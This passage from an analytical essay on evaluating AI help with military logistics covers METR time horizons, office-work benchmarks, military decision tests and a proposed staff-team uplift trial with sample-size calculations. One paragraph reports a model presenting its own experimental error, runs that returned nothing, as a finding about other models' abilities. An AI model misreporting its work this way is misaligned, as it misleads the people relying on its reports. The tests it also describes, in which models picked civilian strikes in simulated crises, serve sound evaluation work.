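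A general-purpose model on the European market has to meet the EU AI Act's rules for models even if an army is among its customers. But the code of practice names only four risks that every signatory must assess, and military logistics is not one of them.

International talks have concentrated on weapons. Governments meeting in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed systems that select and attack targets without further human action, a category that excludes supply software. An American-led declaration of 2023 on the responsible military use of AI is broader because, as the State Department explains it, military AI includes systems for finance, payroll, accounting and promotions. Under the declaration, governments should test such systems and train their users, but it is not binding and sets no limit on how capable the systems may be.

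A limit would also be hard to verify. Satellites can help inspectors count missile launchers, but to check a ban on military planning software, inspectors would have to search an army's computers, and they might find the same program that a civilian port uses to unload grain.

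## How to measure help with logistics and administration

Developers' frameworks leave out logistics and office work, but several tests measure skills used in this work. Most of these tests assess a model on its own, while uplift depends on what people can do with the model that they couldn't do with their other tools.

### Time horizons

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model's *time horizon* is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

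*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and *β* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of ten-hour tasks. But a supply office that leaves a model unattended may need 99 percent reliability, which this model reaches only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

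*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models in early 2025 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning they succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings. The two models came out about 17 months apart, which gives a similar rate of one doubling about every 3.8 months.

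These figures are rough. METR (2026) warned in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase in task length is much easier for models when it goes from 3 minutes to 30 than when it goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

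For logistics, the choice of tasks is a bigger problem. METR's original tasks are mostly programming, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The November update also included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on them. For example, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

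METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A time horizon is therefore of little use for judging how well an AI would handle a backlog of 1,000 purchase requests, where the error rate and the cost per request matter more. It is more useful for a deployment plan, where moving one load affects many others.

Models also do worse in real workplaces than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents perform in the company's own research. The agents finished 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours without help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Their 50 percent horizon in that work may therefore be closer to three hours than to a week. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of one kind of complex coding task.

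In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a different index, and some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible for anyone. But even if the true gap is only a tenth as large, a supply command that assumed a model could do its work as well as it does METR's tasks would badly overestimate the model.

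### Tests of office work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests work closer to that of a supply office. Professionals in 44 occupations, including purchasing agents and shipping and inventory clerks, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Others in the same occupation compared the model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch won or tied slightly less than half the comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 71 percent for GPT-5.2. That score is a year old, and newer models have probably passed it.

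GDPval's tasks give the model one attempt at a finished document. The model can't ask for clarification and nothing changes while it works, whereas headquarters staff constantly have to clarify requests and deal with changes.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy rather than by where the best models will matter most. The paper's own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government. This selection suits tracking the most advanced uses of AI, but GDPval's ordinary clerical tasks are a better measure of help with military administration.

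Much clerical work consists of clicking through forms and updating records, and tests of computer use cover these tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on one such test, OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes per task.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, using the standard it applies to its employees. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of those two models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard.

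A score of 65 percent doesn't mean a model has done 65 percent of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. A supply planner would make a similar mistake by assuming that a depot needed no supplies because it had sent no report.

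Rejected work can still save time if a person can repair it faster than they could do the task from scratch. Epoch's scores can't show whether this happens, because nobody measured people doing the tasks with the model's help.

### Tests of military decisions

The military tests mostly concern fighting. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. It scored each decision from 0 to 1 on the choice of targets, allocation of resources, timing and protection of the force. It also measured how often the recommendations complied with the laws of war.

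| Model | Decision quality, open country | Decision quality, cities | Legal compliance | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The last model is small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing it further, to save memory, cut its legal compliance to 7.5 percent. An army that wants AI help where connections are poor may have to use a model like this, so a test of the best commercial model would overstate how much the army gains.

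Li and colleagues cut large wars down to single engagements so that the test would cover tactics rather than strategic resource management. This excludes most logistics. They also used three of the nine models they tested as judges, following checklists written by military lawyers. AI judges tend to prefer their own answers, so this may have raised those three models' scores.

WARBENCH has a technique worth copying for supply tests. Li and colleagues reran the scenarios after removing 20 to 80 percent of the sentences or replacing facts with conflicting reports. Testers could likewise delete entries from a list of stocks, or replace them with conflicting figures, and measure how much worse the resulting plan becomes.

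Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, all now old models, for legal and moral risk in 90 simulated crises across three regions. Drinkall counted how often the models chose civilian targets or targets with both civilian and military uses, and scored the average and highest civilian harm they accepted. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, which a single-question test would have missed. A supply test should likewise last long enough for early mistakes to affect later decisions.

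These scores could help an army avoid a dangerous model. They say almost nothing about how much faster it could move food and fuel.

### A trial with staff teams

An uplift trial could measure that directly. Suppose the organisers prepare three tasks, each lasting two or three days:

| Task | The team receives | Change midway |
|---|---|---|
| Relief deployment | 2,000 loads of tents, food and vehicles, with 12 ships and three ports | A storm closes one port |
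| Broken supply database | 50,000 stock records with 200 planted errors | A second depot sends its records in another format |
| Backlog of purchases | 400 requests, a budget and the purchasing rules | The budget falls by a fifth |

The relief deployment needs the same planning as a military one, and models are less likely to refuse to help with it. The organisers can also publish it without revealing any war plans.

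Next, evaluators recruit teams of, say, four people who have worked in military staffs, freight companies or relief agencies. They group teams with similar experience and randomly assign half of each group to use AI. If teams chose for themselves, the keenest AI users might choose the AI, and evaluators couldn't separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the model.

Both groups get ordinary tools, including spreadsheets, web search, planning software and a solver, and the AI teams also get the model. Each group needs the same amount of practice with its own tools. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) doubted that language models would offer much in logistics beyond existing inventory software. They were writing about GPT-4-generation models, but only a comparison with good existing software can resolve their doubt.

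Every team gets the midway change at the same hour and without warning. A team that has already finished has to reopen its plan. This separates teams that can replan from those that produced one good schedule but no longer understand how it works.

Afterwards, a clerk copies all the plans into the same layout, because tidier copies of human plans seemed to get better grades in the old CADET experiment. Assessors then grade the plans without knowing which teams had AI. They judge things a program can't easily check, such as whether a port manager could follow the instructions.

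Four measures cover the rest:

- **Time** runs from the start to the first complete plan, and again from the midway change to a complete new plan.
- **Feasibility** is whether the plan obeys every limit in the true data, which only the organisers have.
- **Late tonnage** is the total of tons multiplied by days late when a simulator carries out the plan.
- **Undetected errors** are the wrong entries left in the team's final database.

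The simulator has to use the true port limits, so that if a plan exceeds one, the surplus cargo waits offshore and counts as late.

Errors the team adds also count. If a team fixes 180 of the 200 planted errors but spoils 30 correct entries, 50 wrong entries remain. A model that "corrects" unusual but accurate records could do badly on this measure while appearing to work very fast.

The organisers should say in advance which result matters most. Four measures on three tasks give 12 comparisons. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one looking significant at the 5 percent level.

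Testing the model without a team is also worthwhile, because it takes only computing time and shows whether people improve the model's work or make it worse. In the computer-based biology trial, the models alone often outscored the novices who used them.

### How many teams

The number of teams depends on how large an effect the trial should be able to detect. Let *d* be the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation among teams. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

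*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² = 15.7/*d*²

The first number in the brackets comes from the 5 percent risk and the second from the 80 percent chance. A small correction for estimating the standard deviation adds a team or two:

| Effect (*d*) | Teams per group | Teams in total | People, in teams of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 176 | 352 | 1,408 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 52 | 208 |
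| 1.0 | 17 | 34 | 136 |

Suppose teams with ordinary tools take 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 6. AI may save far more than half a standard deviation, or 3 hours. If it cut the average to 8 hours, about six teams per group would be enough to detect the saving. Differences in quality will probably be smaller and need more teams to detect, so they determine the size of the trial.

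Rare failures are even harder to measure. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent in the share of plans with a disastrous mistake would require about 430 teams in each group. That's why the database task has 200 planted errors, which give each team many chances to fail.

The sample size is the number of teams, because four people who write one plan together produce one result. Suppose analysts had 16 teams in each group and counted each group's 64 members as separate results. Their margin of error would be half as wide as it should be, and they would find a statistically significant effect about a third of the time even if AI had no effect. A correct analysis of 16 teams per group would have less than a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

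Scoring each person separately helps only partly, because teammates share a leader and copy each other's ideas. If teammates' scores have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 64 × (1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 102 people, which is 26 teams of four.

A study needs fewer teams if each one does two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. If teams' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 teams in total can detect an effect of half a standard deviation, instead of the 128 needed when each team does only one task. But teams that use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task, which would hide part of the effect.

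### Which abilities to test

The history of military planning and the experience of 2026 suggest measuring six abilities. The first is finishing long, connected tasks. In August 1990, American planners needed 15 to 20 days to build a useful deployment database. A model that could reliably do weeks of connected work would give a small staff a capacity it now lacks. If a model can only do one-hour tasks, people still have to fit the pieces together.

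How well a model handles messy data may predict its military effect better than anything else on the list, because bad records caused so much of the trouble in the Gulf deployment. The test should include questions about facts that are missing from the files, such as trucks that nobody recorded. A model should score higher for recommending a count than for filling in a plausible number.

Replanning matters most once an enemy or a storm starts to interfere. A test of it should measure how many orders a new plan changes as well as how punctual the plan is. If two new plans are equally punctual, but one changes the orders for 5 ships and the other for 80, the second is much more likely to fail, because every change has to reach a crew that may already be at sea.

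Another useful test is whether a model can build software for a specific user, like the US transport command's cable reader, which no vendor would have made for one political adviser. Testers could have a real official discuss a vague problem with the model, then check a month later whether the official still uses the resulting program. If models can do this cheaply, even an office too small to hire programmers could have its own tools.

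Large headquarters divide their work, so a separate test should measure how well many AI agents coordinate. In the relief deployment, one agent might control ships, another trucks and a third fuel, each with its own part of the data. Testers would count missed handovers and double bookings, such as two agents reserving the same crane, because these errors can cancel most of the benefit of using many fast agents. They would compare the results with those of a single agent using the same amount of computing.

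The last ability to measure is making novices useful. Teams of beginners with AI could compete against experienced staffs with ordinary tools. If the beginners did as well, a shortage of trained planners would no longer hold back small states or new armies. The result would matter less for a large army with plenty of specialists. Testing whether beginners gain more than experts would be expensive. Detecting a half-standard-deviation difference between their gains takes 512 teams, four times as many as detecting a gain of that size.

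Logistics planning is desk work, so beginners may gain more from a model's help with it than with laboratory biology. To carry out their plans, they would still need drivers, fuel and a commander who listens to them.

### Difficulties

Results will soon be out of date. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in the year a large trial might take. But the tasks don't have to change as fast. If the organisers keep them secret, they can test each new model alone on the same tasks within days of its release, and repeat the trial with people only when the scores have changed a lot. They can also reuse the results of the teams with ordinary tools, adding a few new teams each time in case the tools or recruits have changed.

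A plan tested in simulation faces no enemy, so a schedule that sends every ship through one port might work in the trial even though a real opponent would attack that port. The organisers could add a person who plays the enemy, sees only what an enemy could plausibly see, and chooses which port or road to close. The trial would still leave out fear, exhaustion and surprise, so it would measure planning rather than fighting power. These omissions matter less for supply lines far from the front, where storms and breakdowns cause most of the delays.

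Publishing the scores might alert armed forces to this use of AI. Large armies already know that AI can help with office work, so the risk is greater with forces that haven't tried it. They could use a ranking of models to decide which to buy. Evaluators could publish the method and a broad result, such as "saves more than half the planning time", and give the rankings and the exact setup only to governments and developers. The drawback is that outsiders would find it harder to check the work.

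Finally, military users can't share classified data. Evaluators can build artificial databases with the same kinds of faults as real ones, but they may get the faults wrong. A better check is to give a military command the whole test as software, so it can run the test on its own records and systems and report only agreed figures, such as hours saved and errors missed. If models that do well on the artificial data also do well on the command's records, the public test is a good guide to real performance. The command might report only flattering numbers, so it should commit to the measures before it sees the results, and an auditor with a security clearance should check the results.
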